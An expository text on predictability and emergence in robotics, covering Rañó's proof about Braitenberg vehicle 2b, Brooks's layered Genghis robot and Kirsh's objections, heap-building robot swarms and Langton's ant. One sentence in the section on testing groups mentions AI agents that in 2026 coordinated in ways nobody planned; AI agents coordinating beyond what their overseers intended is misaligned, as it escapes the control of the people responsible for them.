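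Nakano, Inoue and colleagues (2003), in *Chaotic dynamics in evolutionary autonomous mobile robot*, also found that the surroundings mattered. They used a different measure, the correlation dimension, which is roughly the number of independent quantities needed to describe the states a system keeps returning to. For their miniature robot, it changed in a regular way as they altered the environment. Nehmzow and Walker's result may therefore hold only for their robot, or for pens as similar as their three.

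### Vehicle 2b as a rolling marble

All these exponents come from recordings. In *The bio-inspired chaotic robot* (2014), Iñaki Rañó started from a robot's equations instead. He proved that Braitenberg's vehicle 2b, in which each sensor speeds up the wheel on the opposite side, moves like a frictionless particle in a potential well.

A potential well is like a bowl. A marble rolling in it speeds up on the way down, slows on the way up, and curves towards the lower side. If V is the height of the surface at each point, a particle of unit mass accelerates downhill at a rate equal to the slope. Its acceleration is −∇V, where ∇V is an arrow that points straight uphill and has a length equal to the slope.

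For the vehicle, let F be the speed at which a wheel turns when its sensor is at a given point in the arena. F is high where the light is strong. Let θ be the vehicle's heading, s the distance between its sensors and w the distance between its wheels. Rañó's three equations are then

dx/dt = F cos θ
dy/dt = F sin θ
dθ/dt = (s/w) × (∇F · n)

The first two equations mean that the vehicle moves forward at speed F. In the third, n is an arrow of length one that points to the vehicle's left, so ∇F · n is the rate at which F increases in that direction. The vehicle therefore turns towards the side with more light.

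The proof works out the vehicle's acceleration, with h as an arrow of length one in the direction of the heading.

1. The vehicle's speed changes because it moves to places where F is different. It travels at speed F, and F increases along its path at the rate ∇F · h, so its forward acceleration is F(∇F · h).
2. Anything that moves at speed F while turning also accelerates sideways, at F × dθ/dt. By the third equation, this is (s/w)F(∇F · n).
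3. If the sensors are as far apart as the wheels, s/w = 1. The whole acceleration is then F times [(∇F · h)h + (∇F · n)n]. Since h and n are at right angles, the expression in brackets is simply ∇F split into its forward and sideways parts.
4. The acceleration is therefore F∇F, which is the gradient of F²/2. This equals −∇V if V = −F²/2.

The well is deepest where the light is strongest. The last equation in Rañó's printed derivation has a mistaken minus sign, which would make the particle turn away from the deep part of the well. If s and w differ, the sideways part has the wrong size in step 3 and the acceleration no longer equals F∇F.

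Known results about particles in wells now apply to the vehicle. For instance, the particle's total energy stays constant, and for the vehicle it is always zero because the kinetic energy F²/2 cancels V. Motion in some wells is chaotic, while in simpler ones, such as a well shaped like a parabola, it is regular. Whether vehicle 2b is chaotic therefore depends on how light is distributed across the arena.

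When a single lamp shines equally in all directions, the motion is not chaotic, but the vehicle may not run straight into the lamp as people might expect. Rañó (2012), in *A systematic analysis of the Braitenberg vehicle 2b for point-like stimulus sources*, had already found complex and unexpected paths around such sources. The comparison with a particle makes this easier to understand, since a comet is also attracted to the sun and usually misses it.

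Rañó called his result the first proof of chaotic behaviour in robotics. It proves that a robot with this wiring can behave chaotically. He did not calculate an exponent for any particular arena, so we can't tell whether a given robot is chaotic in a given room until somebody calculates or measures one.

### Why the vehicle never hits the wall

Rañó also proved that the vehicle stays inside its arena if F falls smoothly to zero at the walls and the edges of obstacles. The vehicle keeps slowing down as it approaches a wall, so it can't cross it. It turns away unless it is heading exactly straight at the wall, in which case it could in principle creep towards it for ever.

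Suppose that near a flat wall the vehicle moves at one centimetre per second for each centimetre of distance from the wall. It starts a metre away, heading one degree to the left of straight towards the wall. The light is slightly stronger on the side away from the wall, so the vehicle turns further left. This increases the difference between its sensors and makes it turn faster, which is positive feedback. In this arrangement, the equations imply that the distance from the wall multiplied by the sine of the vehicle's angle from straight stays constant. The vehicle is therefore closest when it is moving parallel to the wall, at a distance of 100 × sin 1°, or about 1.7 centimetres. It gets there in just under five seconds and then heads back into the arena.

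If the vehicle had started one degree to the right, it would have turned right instead of left. The feedback that keeps it away from the wall also magnifies a tiny difference in its heading into a large difference in its path. An observer can therefore be sure that the vehicle will miss the wall, but may not know which way it will turn.

### Rañó's robot

Rañó tested these results with a SCITOS G5 robot in a square arena with sides of 5.3 metres. The robot responded to open floor instead of light. A laser scanner on its front measured the free space to its left and right, and Rañó designed the signal to fall to zero at an obstacle. A motion-tracking system recorded the robot's position.

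He first put a square box in the middle of the arena, with its sides parallel to the fence. The robot drove round it 27 times, always in the same direction, which depended on its starting position and angle. A particle in a symmetrical well behaves the same way.

He then replaced the box with two, halfway along opposite sides, leaving two open areas with a narrower passage between them. The path varied more, but Rañó saw no clear sign of chaos. It became irregular only when he shortened the laser's range, so the robot could no longer detect distant objects. He left the boxes and the program's rule unchanged. In the open areas, the free space the robot measured was now constant, so it drove straight until something came within range, much like a billiard ball crossing a table. Its path showed no clear pattern in a run of more than 30 minutes.

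In a final test with four boxes placed asymmetrically, the path was again irregular. The robot hit nothing and moved faster where there was more space.

Rañó judged the paths chaotic by their appearance and by comparison with a particle. He measured positions but not a Lyapunov exponent. Unlike Vasconcelos and colleagues in later work, he did not report pairs of runs from nearly the same start. Noise in the laser and the wheels could also produce an irregular path. The robot departed from the equations in other ways too. For example, it could not move arbitrarily slowly, so near obstacles the program replaced very low speeds with the motors' lowest turning speed. The tests show convincingly that a small change in one setting can turn regular motion into irregular motion, as the theory allows, but they are weaker evidence that chaos caused the irregularity.

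### What stays predictable

The short horizons apply only to detailed predictions. Nehmzow and Walker recorded the Pioneer bouncing around its empty pen for 109 minutes, more than 400 times the 15-second horizon. At the start, nobody could have predicted where in the pen the robot would finish, only that it would still be inside.

Rañó's proof gives predictions of this kind for vehicle 2b. It shows, without any simulation, that the vehicle stays in the arena, avoids the obstacles and keeps moving. Rañó also argued that a chaotic path comes arbitrarily close to every point of the floor, which would suit a robot that has to clean or patrol a room. This does not follow from chaos alone, because a system may be chaotic and still never enter some regions. In his tests the robot visited some areas more often than others. Running the robot several times and measuring would be a better way to find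 out how much of a floor it covers in an hour.

A robot's average movement can follow a regular pattern even when its individual paths do not. *Closed-loop Robots Driven by Short-Term Synaptic Plasticity* describes a simulated ball-shaped robot that rolls across a plane and is chaotic under some settings. Its chaotic movement was diffusive, so its typical distance from the start doubled when the time quadrupled. In its regular modes, the distance doubled when the time doubled.

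Designers can also choose rules that stop errors from growing. If a robot leaves every wall at a fixed angle, whatever its angle of arrival, each bounce removes any error in its heading. *Information Requirements of Collision-Based Micromanipulation* (2020) analyses several such rules and shows how designers can use the repeating cycles that the robots' paths settle into. A robot in a stable cycle returns to it after a small push, so an observer can predict the robot's path for as long as the robot keeps working.

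Sometimes one can also prove how a run will end without following it. *Guaranteed Escape for a Bouncing Robot in Pipe Chains* (2026) considers an idealised robot that bounces through a chain of straight pipes joined at right angles. A robot that sets off at 45 degrees always gets out in a single pass, and one whose path has an irrational slope (not a ratio of whole numbers) always gets out eventually. For the remaining slopes, a procedure can always determine whether the robot will escape, whereas no procedure can always determine whether a pattern in the Game of Life will stabilise.

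## Brooks's walking robot and the attempt to scale it up

The robots in Nehmzow and Walker's pen had one task at a time. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wanted robots that could do several things at once in ordinary rooms, and he thought he could build them by adding one simple behaviour after another. The best-known result is Genghis, a six-legged walking robot. By 1991 Brooks expected the same method to lead to human-level intelligence.

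### Layers instead of a model of the world

Earlier mobile robots usually worked from an internal description of their surroundings. Shakey, which the research institute SRI built in the late 1960s, updated its description from camera images, used it to make a plan and then carried out the plan. This worked because the engineers had prepared the rooms with even lighting, dark baseboards and blocks painted a different colour on each side. Brooks doubted that any robot could build an equally good description of a cluttered office.

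*A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) proposed the subsumption architecture, a control system made of layers that each produce a complete behaviour. The bottom layer keeps the robot from touching things. The next makes it wander and relies on the bottom layer to prevent collisions. The layers all run at the same time and share no central model of the world. A higher layer can suppress the output of a lower one, much as the tortoises' obstacle response overrode their response to light. The lower layer keeps running and takes over again when the higher one stops.

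Brooks set out eight levels of competence for such a robot. It would avoid contact with objects, wander, explore, build a map, notice changes, reason about the world, carry out plans to change it and, finally, reason about how objects behave and adjust its plans accordingly. He therefore intended from the start to reach reasoning and planning by adding layers.

### Fifty-seven small machines

*A Robot that Walks; Emergent Behaviors from a Carefully Evolved Network* (Brooks, 1989) describes the six-legged robot, which is 35 centimetres long and weighs about a kilogram. Each leg is rigid and has two model-aircraft motors at the shoulder, one to swing it forward and back and one to raise and lower it. The robot can measure the force on each of the twelve motors. It also has two whiskers, six forward-facing infrared sensors and two tilt sensors, one for forward and backward tilt and one for sideways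 tilt. Four small processors run the program, with about one kilobyte of working memory between them.

The program is a network of 57 finite state machines. A finite state machine is always in one of a fixed number of states and moves between them according to simple rules. In Genghis, an incoming message or the end of a timed delay can trigger a change of state. Each machine can also store a few numbers, and the messages between machines are small numbers.

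The two main ways a new machine can affect an existing connection are to inhibit it, so that no messages get through, and to suppress it, so that the new machine's messages get through instead. Either effect lasts only two ticks of the clock, or 0.08 seconds, so the older behaviour returns almost at once unless the new machine keeps sending messages.

Brooks added the layers in the following order. The counts come from his description of each layer.

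| Layer | What it adds | New machines | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | Holds the motors at set positions | 12 | 12 |
| Simple walking | Lifts the legs in a pattern and moves the body forward | 20 | 32 |
| Force balancing | Raises a leg slightly when it presses too hard on the ground | 12 | 44 |
| Leg lifting | Lifts a leg higher on its next step if something resists its forward swing | 6 | 50 |
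| Whiskers | Lifts a front leg higher when a whisker touches an obstacle | 2 | 52 |
| Pitch stabilisation | Switches off force balancing in some legs when the robot tips steeply | 2 | 54 |
| Prowling | Lets the robot walk only when something warm moves nearby | 2 | 56 |
| Steered prowling | Turns the robot towards the movement | 1 | 57 |

Each row results in a working robot, and Brooks never had to change the machines he had already built. Genghis's eight layers do not correspond to the eight levels of 1986, because they all concern standing, walking and following, which belong near the bottom of that list.

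### Where the gait comes from

The walking layer consists mostly of reflexes. Suppose all six legs point straight out to the side and one takes a step.

1. A machine called "walk" sends a trigger to the leg. This briefly overrides the reflex that keeps the leg down, and the leg rises.
2. Another reflex swings any raised leg forward. Suppose it swings this one by 25 degrees.
3. A balancing machine adds up the swing angles of all six legs, counting forward as positive and backward as negative. The sum is now 25, so the machine keeps telling the legs to move back slightly. The raised leg does not receive these messages, because its own reflex suppresses them.
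4. The other five legs stop when each has moved back 5 degrees and the sum is zero again. Their feet are on the floor, so this pushes the body forward.
5. The first leg comes down in its new position, and "walk" triggers another leg.

None of these machines has an instruction to move the robot forward. The balancing machine uses negative feedback to keep a sum at zero, and the robot moves because its feet grip the floor. If someone held the robot in the air, its legs would make the same motions without moving it forward.

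One machine, "walk", does, however, control the order of the steps. Brooks built two versions of it. One triggers a different leg every 0.4 seconds, from back to front, and the other triggers three legs together every 1.2 seconds, which gives the alternating tripod gait of many insects. Swapping this one machine changes the gait. Brooks claimed only that walking can arise from simple reflexes "with little central control", and the robot supports this claim.

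Pattie Maes and Brooks later wrote a different program for Genghis that gave each leg its own behaviours and a learning rule. A switch on the robot's belly provided negative feedback. After about twenty trials per leg, over a minute or two, the legs stopped flailing and settled into the alternating tripod. In this program, the order of the steps also came from interaction between the legs.

Five steps of reasoning are enough to derive Genghis's forward movement, so it is not weakly emergent in Bedau's sense. It also did not surprise Brooks, who designed the network carefully to produce it. The robot's exact path over rough ground would be much harder to derive, because it depends on where each foot lands.

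### Rough ground and warm bodies

With only the first two layers, the robot tilts a great deal as it climbs over things. Brooks tested the improvements by having it cross a single obstacle five centimetres high and recording its tilt for 12 seconds. Force balancing reduced the variation in pitch by 35 per cent and in roll by 28 per cent. Pitch stabilisation reduced the variation in pitch by another 17 per cent and left roll about the same. Brooks gives one figure for each arrangement and does not say how many runs it came from.

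Brooks added pitch stabilisation to correct a side effect of force balancing. When the robot tips forward, its front legs carry more weight. The force-balancing machines respond by raising those legs slightly, so the front sags and the robot tips further. Negative feedback in each leg thus creates positive feedback in the whole body. Brooks could correct this without rebuilding anything, but he had to add a new layer. Eight layers form 28 pairs that might interfere in this way, and a hundred would form 4,950.

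The last two layers make Genghis follow people. The prowling machine keeps the robot still by blocking the triggers that lift the legs, and lets them through only for a short while after the infrared sensors detect movement. The steering machine shortens the backward stroke of the legs on the side where the movement is, so the robot turns to that side, as a rowing boat turns towards the side with the weaker oar. Genghis can follow someone who walks slowly, though Brooks notes that none of the messages that reach the leg circuits refers to that task.

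### Intelligence in the eye of the observer

By 1991 Brooks had turned this observation into the general claim that intelligence is in the eye of the observer. He meant that a machine's intelligence comes from its components interacting with each other and with the world, not from any one component, and that an observer can judge it only from the machine's whole behaviour in its surroundings.

His best example was Herbert, a robot that Jonathan Connell built in the same laboratory to collect soft-drink cans. Herbert kept no information for longer than three seconds, and its behaviours sent no messages to each other. When Herbert lined up with a can, its wheels stopped. The behaviours controlling the arm detected that the wheels had stopped and made the arm reach out. When the can came between the fingers and interrupted a beam of infrared light, the hand closed. If a person handed Herbert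 a can, it took the can and pulled back its arm as though it had found the can itself.

Herbert then had to return to where it started. It used a compass and rules such as turning left after going south through a door. One set of rules applied when its fingers were apart and another when they were holding a can. Brooks pointed out that Herbert seemed to be planning paths and building maps when it was doing neither. This supports Braitenberg's claim that observers overestimate the complexity of a mechanism.

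However, Herbert's abilities do not depend on an observer's judgement. Herbert and a robot with a good map could look equally intelligent until someone carried them to a different part of the building and gave each a can. Herbert's rules would then probably lead it the wrong way, while the robot with the map might find its way home.

Brooks also justified starting with insects by pointing to evolution, which took much longer to perfect perception and movement than to add the reasoning that people usually regard as intelligence. He inferred that perception and movement are the harder part and that reasoning depends on them. *Intelligence without Representation*, a retrospective on his paper of the same name, quotes his view that human-level intelligence was still too poorly understood for anyone to divide it correctly into parts. He therefore preferred to build complete but simple creatures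 and improve them step by step. In 1991 he wrote that the approach could be extended to "the whole story", including human intelligence, and that whether he was right was an empirical question.

### Kirsh's objection

In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man* (1991), David Kirsh, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, asked how much of human activity Brooks's method could cover. He attributed to Brooks the view that 97 per cent of what people do needs no concepts. Kirsh meant by a concept more than a response to a type of object. A creature has the concept "red" only if it can recognise what red things have in common and combine that idea with others, including in imagined situations. It can then think of an apple or a coat of paint as red without seeing either.

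Kirsh agreed that people can do a great deal without concepts. He called an action situation-determined if the creature can perceive enough from where it is to choose a good move, and if no such move leads to a trap later. Solving a jigsaw puzzle is an example, because a player can see or feel whether a piece fits, and a piece in the right place never makes it harder to place the others.

He then listed activities that often do not meet these conditions:

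- dealing with other agents, whose behaviour one has to predict
- preparing for events beyond the reach of the senses
- using advice or a recipe, which somebody else has stated from a different point of view
- solving problems, such as working out how much paper a parcel needs
- creative activities, including much of language and music

Making tea for guests involves both kinds of action. A robot like Brooks's might pour and stir well, but someone first has to put out enough cups and arrange them so that they can be carried safely to the parlour. Putting out enough cups requires knowing how many guests are in the other room, which can't be seen by looking at the tray.

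Kirsh made a similar argument about learning. Suppose a robot picks up cola cans by detecting a red streak and a shiny circle. These features don't identify a coffee cup, so the designer has to add another detector. A robot that represented shape, weight and texture separately could apply what it had learned from cans to cups. The alternative is a table with a grasp for each combination of properties. A hundred shapes and ten degrees each of hardness, smoothness and weight would require 100,000 entries.

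Building better robot insects does not answer these objections, because wandering, avoiding obstacles and following corridors are situation-determined. Kirsh and Brooks agreed that robots could do these things without concepts, but disagreed about the other activities.

Some of Kirsh's reasoning is less secure. He often argues that it is hard to see how a machine could do something without concepts, but people had said similar things about walking without central control. He also thought that to find its way back to a place, a creature would need a record of it that did not depend on the creature's viewpoint, because the place looks different from the other side. Herbert found its way back with a compass and a few rules, but Connell had worked out those rules in advance, so some of the knowledge that Kirsh thought necessary was Connell's.

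### The nearest thing to a reply

Brooks answered such criticisms in the same year. He said he had rejected only the traditional kind of representation, in which a central system manipulates symbols. A layer could contain a partial model of the world if its task required one.

His example was Toto, which Maja Matarić built to find its way around offices. As Toto followed the walls, it assigned a small group of state machines to each landmark it detected and linked the groups for neighbouring landmarks. To send the robot somewhere, another layer activated the group for the destination. The activation spread along the links, adding up the distance, until it reached the group for the robot's current position, where it indicated which way to go. The linked groups were the robot's map, built from state machines like the rest of the program, and no central planner read it.

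Toto could travel to places it could not see, so it partly meets one of Kirsh's conditions. But it used an internal model to do this, which Kirsh had said such tasks would need. He had also allowed that a machine might have concepts without passing symbols around. Toto narrows the disagreement, but it does not show that layers can deal with advice, other people's intentions or a new recipe.

Brooks conceded that nobody could yet say whether the approach would scale to arbitrarily complex systems, and said the same was true of traditional AI. He pointed to a new six-legged robot with 23 motors and more than 150 sensors. He also reported that interactions became more complicated as the number of layers grew, so his group had added ways to switch whole parts of a network on and off. His robots had learned maps, calibration and how to coordinate existing behaviours. But none had learned a new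 behaviour module, and an attempt to produce one by simulated evolution had failed, so people still had to design every new layer. In *Challenges for Complete Creature Architectures*, Brooks admitted that nothing built so far came close to what many people in the field dreamed of.

### Cog and the vacuum cleaner

Brooks moved on to a humanoid robot without first building a robot reptile and then a robot mouse. In 1993 he and Lynn Andrea Stein proposed a five-year project to build one, which became Cog. They hoped the project would connect with theories of consciousness in its later years. They expected to show that humanoids acting on immediate sensory data behave more like people than humanoids that build an elaborate model of the world.

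Cog had a head, a torso and arms, but no legs. It learned to follow movement with its eyes and to point at objects. Brooks, Ferrell and colleagues (1998) based their work with it on four themes: development, social interaction, embodiment and the integration of different abilities. These are much broader than the original method of adding layers. Two years later, Adams, Breazeal, Brooks and a colleague wrote in *Humanoid Robots* that robots in general were still far less intelligent and flexible than robots in fiction. Work on Cog ended in the early 2000s without producing anything like human-level intelligence, and the robot went to the MIT Museum.

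The method did much better commercially. In 1990 Brooks founded iRobot with Helen Greiner and Colin Angle, who had designed much of Genghis's electronics. Its Roomba vacuum cleaner, which went on sale in 2002, combined simple behaviours such as spiralling, following walls and turning away from obstacles. Cleaning a floor suits this approach because a wrong turn, like a wrong move in Kirsh's jigsaw puzzle, does no lasting harm. The early models had no map, but in 2015 the company introduced a model that builds one as it cleans, which helps it cover several rooms systematically.

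Brooks has since become one of the better-known sceptics about predictions in AI. In 2001 he wrote in *Nature* that robots and artificial life had not become as lifelike as researchers had hoped. He suggested that the reasons might include badly chosen parameters, overly simple surroundings, too little computing power or an undiscovered principle of biology. In a 2017 essay he warned against inferring a machine's general competence from its performance on one task, though the same inference can be reasonable for a person. In 2025 he argued that the new humanoid robots would not learn to use their hands well from videos, because videos contain no information about touch.

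Genghis shows how easily someone could make the mistake Brooks described in 2017. Standing and walking took 32 state machines, but following a person took only three more. Anyone who extended this trend would have expected higher abilities to need very few extra machines. Three were enough for following because the robot could already walk and the direction of a warm, moving body is easy to detect, but neither fact helps a robot work out how many cups to put on a tray.

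Genghis succeeded at tasks that Kirsh had already conceded layers could handle, so its success was very weak evidence about the tasks he had not conceded. Cog's failure to reach human-level intelligence does not prove that layers could never have done it, since the project may also have lacked computing power, better sensors or time. Expecting a method to extend a long way is sometimes right, as it later was for language models, whose abilities grew with scale.

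## Robots that gather objects into heaps without being told to

Brooks extended a robot's abilities by adding layers to its program. Other roboticists in the 1990s kept the program very simple and put several robots to work in the same space. In two of their experiments, the robots gathered scattered objects into heaps, although none had instructions to build a heap or could tell a large heap from a small one.

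### Obstacle avoidance that pushes cubes

Maris and te Boekhorst, of the University of Zurich, described the simpler experiment in *Exploiting Physical Constraints* (1996). They put small wheeled robots, called Didabots, into a square arena scattered with polystyrene cubes. According to Pfeifer and Scheier's *Representation in Natural and Artificial Agents* (1998), the robots' only rule was to turn right if the left infrared sensor detected something and turn left if the right one did. The rule was meant to make the robots avoid obstacles, but they also gathered the cubes into heaps.

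1. When a cube lies to one side, the sensor on that side detects it. The robot turns away and the cube stays where it is.
2. When a cube lies straight ahead, it falls in the gap between the areas that the two sensors cover. The robot drives on and pushes the cube in front of it.
3. The robot keeps pushing until one of its sensors detects something else. If this is a second cube, the robot turns away and leaves the first cube beside it.
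4. Two cubes together are more likely than one to stop the next robot that comes past with a cube, so the pair tends to grow.

After about 20 minutes, the cubes lay in a few clusters or along the wall, where Walter's tortoises had also left the objects they pushed. The subtitle of the 1996 paper describes this as heap formation through "behavioral error", because a robot that avoids obstacles should not run into cubes.

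The result depended on the robot's shape. When the sensors were at the front, robots running the same program avoided the cubes most of the time and built no heaps. For heaps to form, the cubes also had to be no wider than the distance between the two sensors, according to *Clustering Objects with Robots That Do Not Compute* (Gauci, Chen and colleagues, 2014).

Gauci and colleagues add that no clusters formed when there was only one robot. This is puzzling, because none of the four steps requires a second robot. In *How the Body Shapes the Way We Think*, Pfeifer and Bongard (2006) suggest that one robot could in theory do the same work more slowly, but that a robot often gets stuck in the arena and, if it is alone, stays stuck. In a group, they suggest, another robot eventually bumps into it and frees it. An experimenter could test this by freeing a lone robot by hand whenever it got stuck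 and seeing whether heaps appeared.

### Eighty-one pucks

In *From Local Actions to Global Tasks* (1994), Beckers, Holland and Deneubourg wanted their robots to build heaps. They took the idea from ants, which collect their dead nestmates into piles. Deneubourg and others had shown that such piles will form if an ant is more likely to drop a corpse near other corpses.

Each robot was about 20 centimetres long and pushed a C-shaped gripper along the floor in front of it. The gripper scooped up flat round pucks, 4 centimetres across, and closed a switch when it was pushing three or more. Two infrared sensors detected walls and other robots but not the pucks. The program had three behaviours, in this order of priority:

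- If there is an obstacle, turn away from it through a random angle, keeping any pucks in the gripper.
- If the switch is closed, reverse for one second, which leaves the pucks behind, and then turn through a random angle.
- Otherwise, drive straight ahead.

Beckers and colleagues laid out 81 pucks in a regular grid in an arena 2.5 metres square. They let one to five robots run until all the pucks were in a single cluster, stopping the robots every ten minutes to record the clusters. They ran three trials with each number of robots.

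Within about ten minutes, most of the pucks were in small clusters. Some of these clusters then grew quickly, while robots that struck other clusters at an angle carried off a puck or two. In the last and longest phase, the robots slowly moved pucks between two or three large clusters. Once the largest cluster had more than about 25 pucks, it stayed the largest until it contained all the pucks. The robots could not detect that they had finished, so they kept removing the occasional puck and bringing it back.

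Three robots were the fastest, finishing in slightly under 126 minutes on average. One or two robots also completed the task but took longer. With four and five robots, the average time rose again.

### Coordination through the surroundings

The robots sent each other no signals, but each one affected what the others did by moving pucks. The biologist Pierre-Paul Grassé named this kind of coordination "stigmergy" in 1959, while studying how termites build nests. A termite puts down a ball of scented mud, and the scent makes other termites more likely to put theirs in the same place. The mud builds up into columns. Scent from neighbouring columns makes the termites build towards them, and the tops meet in arches. Holland and Melhuish, in *Stigmergy, Self-Organization, and Sorting in Collective Robotics*, define stigmergy by this loop, in which earlier changes to the surroundings trigger behaviour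 that changes them again.

Beckers and colleagues compare this with sending a message. A robot that radioed "put your pucks here" would have to know where it was, and the receiver would have to remember the message until it reached the spot. With a heap, the robots need no such knowledge or memory, because the heap stays in place and affects any robot that runs into it. It also affects the robot that built it, which is why one robot can do the task alone. But a robot must come across the heap by chance, which may take a long time.

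### Why large heaps grow

Pucks move from small heaps to large ones, even though the switch responds in the same way to three pucks as to thirty. Beckers and colleagues found the reason in the geometry of the heaps. A robot that runs into the middle of a heap meets too many pucks to push, so it reverses and leaves behind whatever it was carrying. It can take pucks away only by clipping the edge. A large heap has a wider middle than a small one, but its edge is no easier to clip.

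As a hypothetical example, suppose two heaps are left in the arena. One has 9 pucks and a radius of 6 centimetres, and the other has 36 pucks and a radius of 12 centimetres. A robot crosses the arena in a straight line that is equally likely to fall anywhere across the 250-centimetre width.

If a robot carrying no pucks or one puck hits the outermost centimetre of the small heap, on either side, it takes one puck away. If it is carrying none and hits the next centimetre in, it takes two. Otherwise, it drops any pucks it has brought. A robot carrying two always drops them, since touching one more puck closes the switch. For the large heap, each strip is 0.9 centimetres wide.

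A robot carrying one puck therefore has 2 chances in 250 of taking a puck from the small heap and 10 in 250 of adding one. Over 1,000 crossings, it takes 8 and adds 40, so the heap gains 32. The other figures come from the same calculation.

| Pucks the robot is carrying | Change to heap of 9, per 1,000 crossings | Change to heap of 36, per 1,000 crossings |
|---|---|---|
| None | −24 | −22 |
| One | +32 | +82 |
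| Two | +96 | +192 |

The large heap does better in every row. But robots can only add pucks they have taken from somewhere, so one heap has to shrink for the other to grow. With these numbers, a robot carries no puck on about 82 per cent of its crossings. Counting both empty and loaded crossings, the small heap loses about 8 pucks per 1,000 crossings, and the large heap gains them. Each puck the large heap gains makes it more likely to gain another, and this positive feedback continues until the small heap is gone.

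In *Self-Organized Clustering of Square Objects by Multiple Robots*, Song, Kim and Shell tested a more general version of this argument. According to an earlier theory, a single heap will form if the ratio of removals to deposits falls steadily as heaps get larger. In the example above, this ratio is about 1.6 for the small heap and 0.7 for the large one. Song and colleagues measured the ratio for five real robots and twenty square boxes, and it fell steadily for all but one of the combinations of programs they tried.

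The exception involved the walls, which act like very large heaps because robots leave objects against them and rarely get them off again. When the robots ran a simple program much like that of Beckers and colleagues, most clusters formed along the walls. Song and colleagues wrote two new programs. "Diggers" follow the walls and pry boxes loose, while "twisters" do this for only a few seconds at a time and spend more time in the middle. Two twisters and three diggers built a large central heap in all three runs. When all five robots were diggers, they loosened the boxes but rarely brought them to the middle, and the ratio did not fall steadily.

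### Why a fourth robot did not help

Beckers and colleagues attributed the slowdown to robots getting in each other's way. Two robots form one pair that can meet, three form three pairs, four form six and five form ten, so the number of meetings should rise faster than the number of robots. To check, they arranged the pucks in five equal clusters and counted the meetings over twenty minutes. With four robots there were just over 100 more meetings than with three. A meeting takes about four seconds and occupies two robots, so 100 meetings use up more than 13 of the 20 minutes of work that the fourth robot adds.

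But this still leaves the group with almost seven extra minutes of work, so lost time alone would make four robots slightly faster than three, not slower. The rest of the slowdown probably comes from damage to the heaps. Avoiding obstacles has priority over dropping pucks, so when two robots meet beside a heap, they may break it up as they turn away from each other. Chance may also have contributed, since there were only three runs for each number of robots.

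### Who could have predicted the heaps

Anyone who knew where the Didabots' sensors pointed could have predicted, by considering a cube straight ahead, that the robots would push it. The heaps follow in a few more steps of reasoning, so they are not weakly emergent in Bedau's sense. This resembles the tortoises' mirror dance, which Walter thought he should have foreseen. Someone who had only the program could not have predicted the heaps, because the same program produces no heaps when the sensors are at the front.

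Beckers and colleagues intended their robots to gather pucks and were ready to improve them until they did so reliably, but they were at first surprised that the process ended with a single cluster. They later explained this by the geometry, without a simulation, so a careful analyst could in principle have predicted it. They went too far in calling a single cluster inevitable, because their argument depends on the heaps being roughly round and the robots' paths being spread evenly over the floor. They also accepted that, with enough robots, clusters might break up so often that the task would never end.

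The heap's location was unpredictable because the robots turned through random angles, but the researchers found they could choose it by putting a large saucer on the floor. Three robots built the heap around the saucer in 126 minutes. The researchers then tried a saucer and a larger plate together, to see which would attract more pucks. After 300 minutes, the plate was sitting on top of a cluster containing most of the pucks, and the robots were gradually moving the saucer towards it. Beckers and colleagues remarked that neither of these things would have happened in a simulation. A programmer who thinks of a saucer as a fixed marker would not make it movable.

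### What the program leaves out

In both experiments, the program is only one of the things that an observer would need to know.

| | Didabots | Puck-pushing robots |
|---|---|---|
| Program | Turn away from whatever a sensor detects | Turn at obstacles, back off from three or more pucks, otherwise go straight |
| Body | A gap between the sensors | A gripper that holds pucks during a turn, and a switch set to three |
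| Objects | Light cubes that fit in the gap | Pucks too low for the sensors to detect |
| Walls | Collect some of the cubes | Flexible, so that robots can reach pucks lying against them |
| Group | No clusters with one robot | One robot is enough, but three are fastest |

Georgia Tech's *Simple Robots, Smart Algorithms* describes robots from which researchers had removed all sensors, communication, memory and computation. As a group, the robots could still carry out a set of tasks because of their physical characteristics.

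### Testing one robot alone

A single Didabot tested in an empty arena would have avoided the walls, and one tested with cubes would have pushed some of them and got stuck. If Gauci and colleagues are right, neither test would have revealed that a group of Didabots builds heaps.

A test of a single puck-pushing robot would have revealed that the pucks end up in one heap only if it had run for more than two hours. After ten minutes, an observer would have seen many small clusters and no sign that one of them would absorb the rest. Even a complete test would not have shown that a fourth robot slows the work, because a lone robot never meets another.

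Testing a small group is better, but it may still miss what happens in a large one. One very simple rule for gathering robots provably always works for two, but groups of four or more can get stuck for ever if they follow it exactly. A little error in their movements can free them. Rare faults also matter more in large groups. If each robot has one chance in a thousand of making a certain mistake during a run, ten tests of a single robot will probably never show it, but in a group of 1,000 at least one robot will make it in 63 per cent of runs. *Error Cascades in Collective Behavior* (2017) reports that a simple, well-understood algorithm turned out to be highly sensitive to rare errors when it ran on 1,000 robots. Members of a group may also coordinate in ways that nobody planned, as some AI agents did in 2026.

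Results from small tests sometimes carry over to larger groups. Gauci and colleagues used simulated evolution to find a program for robots with a single sensor, which detects whether an object or another robot is straight ahead. They evaluated each candidate with two robots and five objects. The winning program also worked in simulation with fifty robots and twenty objects: the robots circled the objects and nudged them inwards. In ten trials with five real robots and twenty objects, an average of 86.5 per cent of the objects were in one cluster after ten minutes. In simulation, the program even works with a single robot, so a test of one would have been informative, although the researchers could only establish this by trying larger groups too.

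Even when a whole group of robots passes a test, the result holds only for similar surroundings. Pfeifer and Bongard describe robots that followed the same kind of rules as the simulated birds and recognised each other by bands of brightly coloured tape. They flocked well in the laboratory, and again in the arena on the night before a public event. During the event, some left the flock and headed for the edge of the arena, where many of the children watching were wearing clothes in the same bright colours.

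## Langton's ant and the questions no shortcut answers

The puck-pushing robots depended on details outside their program, such as a saucer light enough to push. In 1986 the computer scientist Christopher Langton, a founder of artificial life research, described a machine without such complications. It moves over an endless grid of white and black squares, and nothing disturbs it. Its rules take a minute to learn, but nobody has proved what it eventually does from every starting pattern.

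### Two rules

Langton's ant stands on one square and faces one of four directions. At each step it does one of two things:

- On a white square, it turns right, paints the square black and moves one square forward.
- On a black square, it turns left, paints the square white and moves one square forward.

Some versions swap left and right, which only produces a mirror image. Suppose the whole grid is white and the ant starts at (0, 0), facing north. The first coordinate is the number of squares east of the start, and the second is the number north.

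| Step | Square | Colour | Turn | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | White | Right | East |
| 2 | (1, 0) | White | Right | South |
| 3 | (1, −1) | White | Right | West |
| 4 | (0, −1) | White | Right | North |
| 5 | (0, 0) | Black | Left | West |
| 6 | (−1, 0) | White | Right | North |
| 7 | (−1, 1) | White | Right | East |
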